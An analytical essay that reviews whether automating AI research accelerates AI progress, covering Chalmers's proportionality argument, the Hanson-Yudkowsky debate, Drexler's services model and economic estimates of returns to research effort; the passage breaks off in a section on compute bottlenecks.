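# Whether automating AI research speeds up AI progress, and how far narrow gains carry over to general ability

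## How AI systems improve, and what the two questions are

Automated AI research means AI systems doing, in part or in full, work that human AI researchers and engineers used to do. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Today AI companies use their own models for a growing share of the coding and testing that goes into the next models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, published a *Technical primer* on the subject on 30 November 2026. It describes a possible feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research and that research produces more capable AI.

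The loop raises two questions. The first is whether automating AI research speeds up AI progress, and whether that speedup then leads to further speedups. The second is whether skill gained in a narrow field, such as a board game, mathematics or AI design, carries over to other fields. The answers to both depend on what makes an AI system better.

### What goes into a better model

The leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. Training adjusts those values a little at a time, using a huge number of examples. It takes a great deal of computing power, or "compute", which developers measure in arithmetic operations.

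Training compute is used for the run that produces the finished model. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas, mostly on smaller models, before they are tried in a large run. Companies also need compute to run finished models for customers and, increasingly, for their own research agents (AI systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own). These uses compete for the same chips, so how a company divides them indicates something about its priorities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has proposed publishing this split. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation alongside the share of AI research that AI performs and the oversight of AI agents.

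The supply of chips is growing quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. Models would therefore keep improving for a while even if AI contributed nothing to research, so any estimate of how much AI speeds up progress has to subtract the improvement that comes from this growth.

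Data is the next input. It includes text, images, code and practice environments, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards it for success. People once built nearly all of these environments by hand. At a workshop in July 2025, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand of them, far more than he could have made alone. This example comes from the workshop's report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

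The last item on the list is research labour, which Toner and colleagues divide between the two main jobs at AI companies. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep them from crashing, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and assemble datasets. The jobs overlap, but the division is useful because AI does much more of the engineers' work than the scientists'.

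Labour and experiment compute need each other. A team short of chips is left with untested ideas, and chips without a team sit idle for want of a good experiment, as Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, observes. Tadepalli borrows a simple formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If AI help makes a company's researchers four times as productive but its experiment compute stays the same, progress runs 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. To make progress four times as fast, the company would have to quadruple its experiment compute too. These numbers depend on the exponents, which are a modelling choice. But wherever experiments constrain progress, the labour speed-up (how many times faster researchers work with AI help than without it) will be larger than the speed-up in AI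 progress.

### Effective compute

A model can improve because its developer used more chips or used them better. Effective compute combines both in one measure by multiplying physical training compute by the gains from software progress, meaning better algorithms, data, code and training methods.

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations. A year later it has more chips and uses 3 × 10^25 operations to train a new one. Its researchers have also found a training method that reaches any given result with half the operations. The new model's effective compute is therefore 3 × 2 × 10^25, or 6 × 10^25, and it should perform about as well as a model trained with the old method on six times the original compute. Without the extra chips, effective compute would still have doubled, and automated research on software could speed up that part of the growth.

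To measure the software part, some companies have begun to track how much compute they need to reach a fixed training loss, according to Toner and colleagues. Training loss is the error that training reduces, which for a language model is roughly how badly it predicts the next piece of text. The measure is convenient, but it doesn't fully capture how useful a model is. A new way of practising long tasks might make a model much more valuable to an engineer while barely changing its loss on ordinary text. The software factor therefore depends on which result researchers hold fixed.

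### A research cycle, and who does which part

In an ordinary project, a researcher might suspect that models would learn mathematics faster if they saw easy problems before hard ones. To test this, someone has to write code that sorts the problems by difficulty and feeds them to the model in order. The team then trains two small models with equal compute, one on sorted problems and one on shuffled ones, and compares their scores.

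If the sorted version wins, the team must work out why. The gap could be luck, some test questions could have slipped into the sorted training set, or the effect could be real in small models but vanish in large ones. If the result holds up, the change joins many others in the next large training run, which costs too much to repeat for every idea. The company then runs the finished model on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), checks it for dangerous abilities and gives it to staff to try. Toner and colleagues found that researchers often start using a new model in their own work before the public can. The cycle then begins again with a better assistant.

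According to AISI, AI agents now write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

The boundary is less clear within each step. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) finds signs of AI in nearly every part of the pipeline, though their strength varies widely. The evidence is strongest for coding. For choosing ideas, the paper cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. In analyzing results, AI already draws charts and picks out patterns across many runs. There is less evidence for supervising a large training run, where engineers rely on rules of thumb and intervene during the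 run.

AI also does a lot of work that outsiders rarely think of as research. Developers use language models to filter training data and grade solutions to problems, at a scale no human staff could match.

Agents are still poor at carrying a project from start to finish. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, accept that AI can do research engineering, create datasets and keep improving a metric that someone has defined for it, but they single out end-to-end research as the obvious gap. In the example above, an agent could well sort the problems, train both models and report the scores. Judging whether the question was worth asking and whether the scores mean what they seem to mean takes research judgement, which is the ability to choose worthwhile questions and experiments and to interpret their results correctly.

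### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who discuss automated AI research often treat three claims as one: that AI does much of the research, that this speeds up AI progress, and that the faster progress sustains itself. Someone can accept one of these claims and doubt the next.

There is plenty of evidence that AI does much of the work. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of its merged code, the code a company accepts into its shared codebase. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers would pay, has recently been doubling about every month, as Emberson shows in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. But these figures measure the amount of activity, and some of the new code is code nobody would have bothered to write when writing it was expensive.

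Even if AI lets researchers do more work, progress may not speed up by as much, because AI may speed up only some of their tasks. If a researcher spends half of a five-day week coding and the other half reading, deciding and talking to colleagues, and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the week's work takes two and three-quarter days. That is a speed-up of about 1.8, and even instant coding could not raise it above 2. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, applies the same reasoning to AI companies. He argues that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise even the total output of code only to a limited extent. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions, and researchers can rearrange their week to do more of the tasks AI has sped up. The size of the loss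 is therefore in dispute, though it seems hard to deny that some of the speed-up is lost.

Company data can mix measures of research activity with measures of model ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) groups its measurements into inputs (such as agent use and how researchers spend their time), process (such as research activity and researchers' own views), and outputs (lines of code changed, experiments, and a capability index). The index is a single score for a model's overall ability, fitted to its results on many benchmarks. Only the index measures how good the models are, while lines of code and experiments measure activity, although OpenAI lists them as outputs. Even a steeper rise in the index would not show that automation was the cause, because compute was growing over the same months.

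An even stronger claim is that progress sustains itself. Suppose AI help cuts the time in which AI software doubles in efficiency from twelve months to six. If every later doubling also takes six months, progress is faster but steady. If the next doublings take five months, then four, then three, with hardware and human staff held fixed, progress is sustaining itself, which is called a software-driven intelligence explosion. If they take seven, nine and then twelve months, improvements are becoming harder to find faster than AI is getting better at finding them. Toner and colleagues call a version of this the "fizzle", in which automation keeps rising, but each round of research yields too little to drive the next, and abilities level off fairly early.

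They also describe a contrasting case, the "expanding pie", in which each newly automated task exposes another that AI cannot yet do. People therefore remain central, but progress may still become very rapid without full automation.

The term "recursive self-improvement" blurs these distinctions. AISI explains that it often refers to full automation of the process, with no human intervention needed. That definition describes who does the work, so a company could meet it and still find progress slowing. AISI acknowledges that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

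### Narrow ability, general ability and two sorts of transfer

An ability is narrow if it covers one kind of task, such as playing chess, and general if it covers many kinds, including some that nobody specifically prepared the system for. The difference is one of degree. Current language models are much closer to general than to narrow, but they are still much better at some things than at others.

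Transfer of skill occurs when training a system on one task improves its performance on another task it wasn't trained on. For example, skill has transferred if developers give a language model extra training on mathematics problems alone and its programming improves. Transfer of method occurs when a technique developed for one task also works for training a system on another. A learning procedure that produces a strong Go player may also produce a strong chess player if engineers use it to train a new system on chess, but the original Go system still cannot play chess.

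When skill transfers, a system improves in a new field at no extra cost, but when only the method transfers, somebody has to collect data or build practice tasks in that field and pay for another round of training. That may be cheap for chess and very expensive for running a hospital ward.

AI design can itself be the narrow field. Participants at a workshop recorded by Toner and colleagues disagreed about how far skill in it would carry over. Some found it self-evident that an AI system good enough to automate AI research would succeed at many other things. Others expected that, without costly work to gather data and adapt the system, such skill would fall far short of what manufacturing, biomedicine or running a company demands. They disagreed partly about sample efficiency, or how little data a system needs to learn a new task, and partly about trial and error. In many fields even the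 best experts cannot find an answer by reasoning alone, and must wait for the results of one experiment, such as growing a cell culture, before they can design the next.

### Where the two questions meet

AI improves most readily on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that can be checked quickly, often by a program. For example, a program can check whether a formal proof is valid or whether code passes its tests. Developers can use these checks to reward correct results in training, and an agent can use them to find its own mistakes. Much valuable work is harder to specify or check. Toner and colleagues call a task "messy" if its goal is imprecise, it depends on a lot of context, it involves other people or changing conditions, or its success is hard to measure. Benchmarks contain few messy tasks because well-specified ones are easier to write and score.

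This affects how to read any measured speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress at the company had roughly doubled. But much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, and in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers it unclear how well the finding applies to more complex work.

Transfer also matters inside the research loop, because research judgement is itself messy, and no program can check within an hour whether a line of research was worth a year's computing power. If training on code and mathematics also improves that judgement, AI can take over the part of the cycle that people still do, and the case for self-sustaining progress becomes much stronger. If it does not, engineering keeps getting faster, but people still choose what to build at their own pace.

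The stakes are similar outside the AI companies. Rapid gains on checkable tasks would change programming and mathematics in any case, but they would change medicine, management or politics quickly only if they carried over to those fields. If each field needs its own data and slow trials, Toner and colleagues expect a lag between highly automated research inside the companies and large effects elsewhere, during which governments and other institutions could still respond.

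## Arguments that better AI design would improve everything else

People argued about automated AI research for half a century before anyone could measure it. The discussion started with Good (1965), who defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

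Good's argument depends largely on his definition of the machine. By that definition, it already surpasses everyone at every intellectual task, including AI design, before it starts designing better machines. A machine that is superb at designing AI but mediocre at medicine doesn't meet the definition, so the argument gives no reason to expect that it would become good at medicine.

Good's earlier version of the argument, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), assumes only a machine good enough to work on designing a better one. He predicted that an explosion would follow and that people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. This starting point is much closer to the research agents that AI companies use today, but unlike the 1965 definition, it doesn't guarantee that a series of machines, each better than the last at designing machines,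 could also do other work such as chemistry.

### The missing premise

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turns that gap into an explicit premise. He finds that Good's reasoning rests on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than its designer, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in fifty generations. If the gain instead halves each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above where it started.

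Chalmers then restates the argument without the word "intelligence", since many people doubt that any single quantity deserves the name. The new version has three premises:

1. There is some capacity G that amplifies itself. Systems with more of it are at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it.
2. People can create systems with more G than they have themselves.
3. Some other capacity H, which people care about, goes up when G goes up far enough.

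G might be programming ability and H some kind of scientific reasoning. The first two premises imply that G explodes, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. The third is needed for the explosion to affect people outside the AI companies. Chalmers lists things people care about, such as doing science, making weapons, bringing about peace and being happy, and observes that most of them do not amplify themselves. Those would explode only if they are correlated with something self-amplifying.

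Chalmers distinguishes strict tracking, in which doubling G at least doubles H, from loose tracking, in which every level of H has some level of G high enough to guarantee it. The argument needs only loose tracking, because a somewhat weak correlation delays the result without preventing it. For example, if G grows 10% per generation and a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G, that increase in H takes 73 generations, instead of the 49 it would take if H grew in proportion to G.

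Loose tracking is an easy condition to meet, so even a very weak correlation can satisfy it. Suppose H starts at 1 and rises by one unit each time G grows tenfold. H can then reach any level in principle, but it reaches 100 only after G has grown by a factor of 10^99, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The premise is true in this case, even though H barely moves in practice. If H has a ceiling that no amount of G can lift, even loose tracking fails. Skill at finding drugs might level off like this once only trials on patients can show whether a drug works, and AI design would then keep improving rapidly while medicine stayed roughly where it was.

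Correlations between human abilities are weak evidence that getting better at AI design would improve an AI's other abilities. As Chalmers points out, abilities that go together in humans need not go together in artificial systems. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* goes further and rejects the idea that all minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, which predictions of an intelligence explosion sometimes assume. On this view, a very capable system may still fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and an excellent score on one type of task, such as an IQ test, does not justify assuming ability at other types.

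Chalmers makes the third premise easier to satisfy in two ways. First, the correlation need only hold within one type of system, provided designers can keep building that type. Second, G need not correlate with H itself, only with the ability to create systems that have H. In his example, a gifted designer of minds may be no happier than anyone else but might well be better at designing happy minds. Similarly, an AI system that is very bad at medicine could still build one that is good at it.

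Chalmers says it is an open question how extensive these correlations are, but he suspects there are enough of them to make any intelligence explosion an interesting one. If something prevents one, he thinks the most likely reason is that people or machines choose not to build the next generation of AI.

### A few deep insights or a large stock of knowledge

Whether a system that is good at AI design would also be good at many other things depends partly on what ability consists of. The economist Hanson and the AI theorist Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008 and debated it live in 2011. Afterwards, Hanson wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) that the key issue is how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. Architecture here means how a mind is organised, as opposed to what it knows.

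Yudkowsky defended the possibility that AI could advance quickly if a few such insights remain and each is very powerful. In this scenario, one team finds an insight and builds an AI system around it. The system finds the next insight sooner than all the other teams combined, rebuilds itself and repeats the process. It may start with almost no knowledge, but it becomes so good at learning that within weeks it has more knowledge than the rest of the world. Every field improves at once because the improvement is in general thinking ability.

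Hanson thinks ability consists mostly of content, meaning many separate pieces of knowledge and technique that had to be found one at a time. He argues that research on innovation shows most value comes from many small improvements, while improvements with wide scope are rare and usually need many small ones to support them. An insight that improved nearly every mental task would have the widest scope of all. He also cites Douglas Lenat, who built Eurisko, the early AI program whose architecture Yudkowsky most respected. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, because the more knowledge a system has, the faster it can learn. His next project, Cyc, was meant to supply that knowledge. Hanson admits that by 2011 Cyc had a great deal of content and still did not learn fast.

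Much of the argument was about why humans dominate chimpanzees. Yudkowsky took this dominance as a sign that a change in brain architecture can improve almost everything a species does. Hanson attributed it to culture. He argued that language let people pass on discoveries precisely, that free hands and wide ranges gave them more use for what they learned, and that culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough support for it, which chimpanzees never had. In a later discussion with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said that the comparison had once seemed fairly compelling, but that the human leap came partly from a sharp cultural shift that AI training won't repeat. I think that is a fair point against using the leap as a forecast.

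Language models take in humanity's accumulated culture in their first training run, so they cannot gain from its arrival a second time.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about what human test scores show. People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, which Yudkowsky counted as evidence for a common underlying factor. Hanson answered that the pattern could come from able people having children together, from skills that support one another, or from some general resource in brain chemistry. None of these explanations requires clever people to have a special architecture.

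Hanson mainly disputed the idea that one team could go from tiny to world-dominating in a few weeks. Someone can agree with him and still expect fast, broad gains, because small contributions accumulate quickly if millions of AI agents are making them. Language models have since provided some support for each side. A single learning method now produces translation, programming and answers to medical questions, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest, but it requires training on an enormous amount of human writing, which is the content Hanson thought mattered.

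### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, rejected the whole idea in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the essay at length and answers it point by point.

Chollet argues that general intelligence doesn't exist. The "no free lunch" theorem proves that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. The intelligent systems we know, such as octopuses and humans, are also specialised, each suited to its own way of life. Chollet suggests that a newborn human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He also locates much of human intelligence outside the brain, in other people, tools and culture. Children who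 grow up in the wild never acquire language. In the summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet concludes that our environment, not our brain, is currently the bottleneck to our intelligence.

Yudkowsky answers the theorem with a coin. One forecaster always gives heads a 73% chance. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which after M heads and N tails gives heads a chance of

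(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 151/227, or about 67%. If the coin's true rate is 73%, the rule does nearly as well as the fixed forecast after a couple of hundred flips. If the true rate is 7%, the rule's estimate moves toward that instead, while the fixed forecast stays badly wrong. A person is more general still, and can spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule can't represent. These abilities help only because the real world has regularities rather than being purely random, and some methods exploit a wider range of regularities than others. Yudkowsky notes that people, unlike octopuses, can work on the Moon.

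This answers the objection based on the theorem, since nobody needs a machine that can solve every logically possible problem. Yudkowsky thinks the wild children prove little either. Human infants have always had other humans around, so there was no selection pressure for brains that could do without them, but engineers can build something different.

Chollet's point about the environment is harder to dismiss. Even a learner using Laplace's rule needs a couple of hundred coin flips. Each flip takes a second, but if each were a clinical trial, learning the same thing would take decades, however good the rule. Also, some methods are more general than others, but that doesn't show that a system skilled at AI design has one of the general ones.

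### Whether the growth would last

How widely the gains carry over would matter less if self-improvement soon slowed. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) disputes the claim that self-improving agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, and calls the growth assumptions behind it "implausible". In the version that *Philosophical Studies* accepted, Thorstad instead calls them "undersupported". This criticism is milder and harder to rebut, since it allows that such growth could happen but holds that its defenders, including Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, have not given good enough reasons to expect it.

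The best reply in Chalmers's paper is that small differences in ability can lead to large differences in what people design. Alan Turing helped bring about the computer, while an average person designs nothing of comparable importance. A 10% gain in ability might therefore lead to breakthroughs that bring a gain of much more than 10%. Chalmers adds that even if returns diminish, a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

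The Turing example compares two people who face the same unsolved problems. Thorstad doubts that growth would continue once earlier designers have made the easier improvements, so the example is better evidence for a large first step than for a large tenth one. The argument from speed is stronger, but faster thinking doesn't make experiments run faster.

Yudkowsky himself asked for firmer evidence in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The paper focuses on "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra ability a system gains when it uses its ability to improve itself. He proposed that each side write down the curve of returns it expects, so that historical evidence could count against it. His own evidence includes the growth of the brain in human ancestors. Brains use a lot of energy, and evolution enlarges them only while the benefit of extra tissue outweighs the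 burden. Yudkowsky takes their long growth as a sign that each addition brought more benefit than the last, presumably because the wiring was improving. This is suggestive, but it concerns evolution's returns on brain tissue, while an AI company needs to know the returns on research. Economists have tried to estimate those more directly.

### Three routes from AI design to other fields

If the loop runs for a while and AI systems become much better at designing AI, some people expect everything else to improve too, but they may have quite different mechanisms in mind.

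**AI design is a general skill.** Good AI design takes programming, mathematics, planning and the ability to interpret surprising results. If a chemist or a hospital manager needs the same abilities, a system that improves at them becomes a better chemist or manager without further training. This transfer of skill corresponds to Chalmers's direct link between G and H.

For this to work, the system has to improve at research skills that are useful in other fields, not just learn things that are useful only in AI research, such as which training settings suit which size of model. It also has to know enough about the other field, or be able to learn it by reading. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) casts doubt on the argument by arguing that AI development consists of loosely connected tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips, none of which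 requires competence at everything. A set of specialised tools could do them all, so AI design could speed up enormously without any of the systems involved becoming broadly capable.

**An AI designer could remain narrow and still build a better general learner.** It could find a training method or architecture that lets a model learn more from the same data, and that model would then learn medicine, law and engineering. This is Chalmers's weaker link, in which one capacity (G) brings the ability to create systems with another capacity (H), rather than H itself.

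This argument holds only if there are still improvements in AI design to find. They could be a few great insights, as in the 2008 debate, or many small ones that add up. They must also work beyond the tasks on which researchers test them. A method that works on well-specified tasks such as coding may do little for messy ones.

A better learner needs less data, but it still needs some. Drexler distinguishes the capacity to learn from competence, which people tend to confuse because the two develop together in humans. An ideal general learning algorithm, he writes, "would enable but not entail" any particular competence. A system's answers cannot contain information that never reached it, and no amount of reasoning from physics alone would reproduce a Wikipedia article. In certain fields, the data come only from slow experiments.

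**The designer builds a specialist for each field.** Drexler proposes this approach and calls it comprehensive AI services. An AI development system takes a request, asks the client to clarify it, suggests designs, assembles existing components, trains them on data from the field, tests the result and upgrades it in use. The product might be a translator or an aircraft designer. A translator benefits from wide knowledge of the world but doesn't need to be able to develop AI. The collection of services as a whole is broad, and it includes the service of creating new ones. Drexler writes in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) that developing services automatically is itself general intelligence.

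Only the method has to transfer here, so this route could succeed even if skill at AI design were useless for anything else. Like any transfer of method, it needs new data and practice tasks for every field, and a way to tell good results from bad. Drexler expects people's work to shift towards describing tasks and judging performance. Those are the hard parts of messy work, and faster engineering speeds up only the other parts.

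In practice the routes overlap. Drexler predicted in a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, that developers would "pounce on" any advance in general learning and build it into a wider range of services. Much of this has happened with language models. Companies train one broad model and adapt it to particular jobs, which makes each specialized model cheaper to build than Drexler's separate systems would have been.

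The distinction still matters for interpreting evidence. If a model trained to design AI does not improve at medicine, that counts against the first route but not against the other two. To test the third, a company would have to give an AI development system a new field whose data had not yet been collected, and record how much time and human help the system needed to produce a competent specialist.

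## Economic models of research that speeds itself up

A feedback loop in AI research can grow or die away. Better software adds to the research workforce, but each improvement also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas are usually harder to find. Economists have studied this growing difficulty for decades. Most recent models of automated AI research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general.

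### Building the standard model

Let A be the level of AI software. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the computing power, A doubles. Let E be research effort, which for now means the number of researchers. Leaving out a constant, Jones's equation for the speed at which A rises is

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is easier to think about:

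growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ reflects duplication. Twice as many researchers get twice as much done if λ is 1, but less than that if λ is below 1, because some of them run the same experiments or wait for one another. The exponent β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same staff improve the software half as fast, in percentage terms, each time A doubles.

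Progress at a company with a fixed staff therefore slows, and the company has to keep hiring to hold it steady. Progress stays steady when β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of E. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If a field's research effort doubles every year and its software efficiency doubles one and a half times a year, r is 1.5.

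Now suppose AI systems take over all the research. The number of automated researchers a company can run depends on its chips and on how efficiently its software uses them. With the chips fixed, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, r is above 1 and each improvement makes the next one come faster, which is a software-driven intelligence explosion. Progress continues at a constant rate if r is exactly 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

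The arithmetic is simplest with no duplication, so that λ is 1 and β is 1/r. At r = 1.5, doubling the software doubles the workforce, and the next doubling takes 2^(2/3), or about 1.59, times as much work. The doubled workforce therefore finishes it in about 0.79 times as long (1.59/2). At r = 0.7, the next doubling takes about 2.69 times as much work, so the doubled workforce needs about 1.35 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, five doublings take about three years and four months at r = 1.5 and almost ten years at r = 0.7.

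### What past research suggests about r

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill used historical data to estimate r for three areas of AI research. For language models their central estimate is 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, is the widest, from 0.38 to 2.71. All three central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for language models excludes values below 1, at which the loop would slow down. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) lists the estimates for language models and computer vision beside an earlier estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

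Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, worked out how much acceleration the three estimates imply. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people from OpenAI and Anthropic. Averaging across the three areas gave them λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of the software then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. For progress to become ten times as fast, the software has to double about 8.5 times. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability currently halves about every four and a half months through better software, so nine doublings take

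4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After about a year and a half, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Here λ is above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Jones's model normally rules this out, but it has little effect on the result. With λ set to 1 and r left at about 1.39, the same calculation gives about 23 months.

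The more important assumption is that r stays the same throughout. By the end, the software is over 350 times as efficient, and the automated workforce has grown by the same factor. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested models of this kind against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion. They also accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because computing has physical limits.

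In another respect the calculation is cautious, because it starts from today's pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, once models reach expert level at today's running costs. They divide the 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) that the company can generate in a day by the roughly half a million that a model produces in a run of up to eight hours on research tasks. The range allows for a tenfold error either way. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. If millions of automated researchers arrived at once, progress would jump before the loop completed its first cycle, unless something other than labour held it back.

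The estimates of r are open to more serious doubts. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the authors who published papers in each area. This misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas the area borrowed, which can make the estimate too high or too low, depending on whether those fields grew faster or slower than the area. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of tools, and so may be too low.

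Estimates of r are probably too high because they draw on a period when computing power grew rapidly. Some methods help large models much more than small ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. According to Tadepalli, only about 2.6-fold of that is independent of scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, the gains that depend on scale might run out, and r would be lower than the historical record suggests.

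*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers another possible explanation for Gundlach's finding. Developers knew they would have more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for different methods, but nobody knows how many of those exist.

### The work that AI cannot do

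The calculations so far assume that AI does all the research. If it does only part, the remaining work can limit the overall speedup, which is Amdahl's law again. Suppose a project consists of steps that must follow one another, and AI makes 90% of the work ten times faster. The project then takes 0.9/10 + 0.1, or 0.19, of the original time, making it about 5.3 times faster. The 10% of the work that people still do takes up more than half of that time. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project could go only ten times faster. Automating 99% of the work would raise that limit to a hundred times.

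Work that has to happen in sequence is the worst case. Within a company, people can move from automated tasks to the ones that remain, and plentiful AI work can partly make up for scarce human work. For example, a team that is short of people with good judgement might simply test ten versions of an idea instead of carefully choosing one. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, extra AI work cannot make up for missing human work at all. In Tadepalli's model, the most that research output can rise with unlimited AI labour is

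1 / (share of tasks only people can do)^(1/(1−σ))

When that share is a tenth and σ is 0, the limit is ten times, the same as for the project above. When σ is 0.61, a value Tadepalli takes from a model by Epoch AI, the limit is about 370 times. Nobody has measured σ for AI research tasks, so the size of this bottleneck is largely a guess. But in both cases the limit rises as the human share shrinks, and the models can help examine whether it shrinks fast enough.

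### Capability and efficiency

The standard model measures research labor by the number of researchers. Tadepalli observes that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead models research as a range of tasks. AI can improve in capability, which is the share of tasks it can do, and in efficiency, which is how much it gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power.

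An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with less and less compute, but the project still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks, and the number of automated workers never grows. In the long run, the slower of the two limits overall progress, so the return on each has to be above 1.

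For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the amount of work AI does with a given amount of computing power rises about 2.5-fold a year, while staff numbers at leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth rates is 1.07. For capability, there is no list of research tasks to check off, so Tadepalli infers the automated share from the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. By this method, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people, and the return is 3.45.

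Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and an explosion occurred in 49% of them. In another 37%, only efficiency fell short. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since it depends on how wide a range the author chose for each input.

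The capability return looks comfortably high, but the 60% figure comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If Tadepalli had counted tasks that took more than an hour, the return would have been about 1.4.

Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. The central figure combines four estimates of efficiency growth. The lowest, which counts only the gains that don't depend on scale, would by itself give a return of about 0.1.

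Tadepalli's model assumes that people always keep some tasks, so it cannot describe what happens after full automation, the case Chan and colleagues calculate. It treats an AI system with better research judgement than any person only as a more efficient worker on tasks that need judgement, although choosing better questions might change what all the other workers do. The model also leaves out experiment compute, which many sceptics consider the main obstacle.

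### Chips for experiments

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. Greenblatt's formula for software progress gives labour an exponent of 0.55, so if experiment compute is fixed, progress sustains itself only when r for the two inputs together is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between labour and compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what happens at other values.

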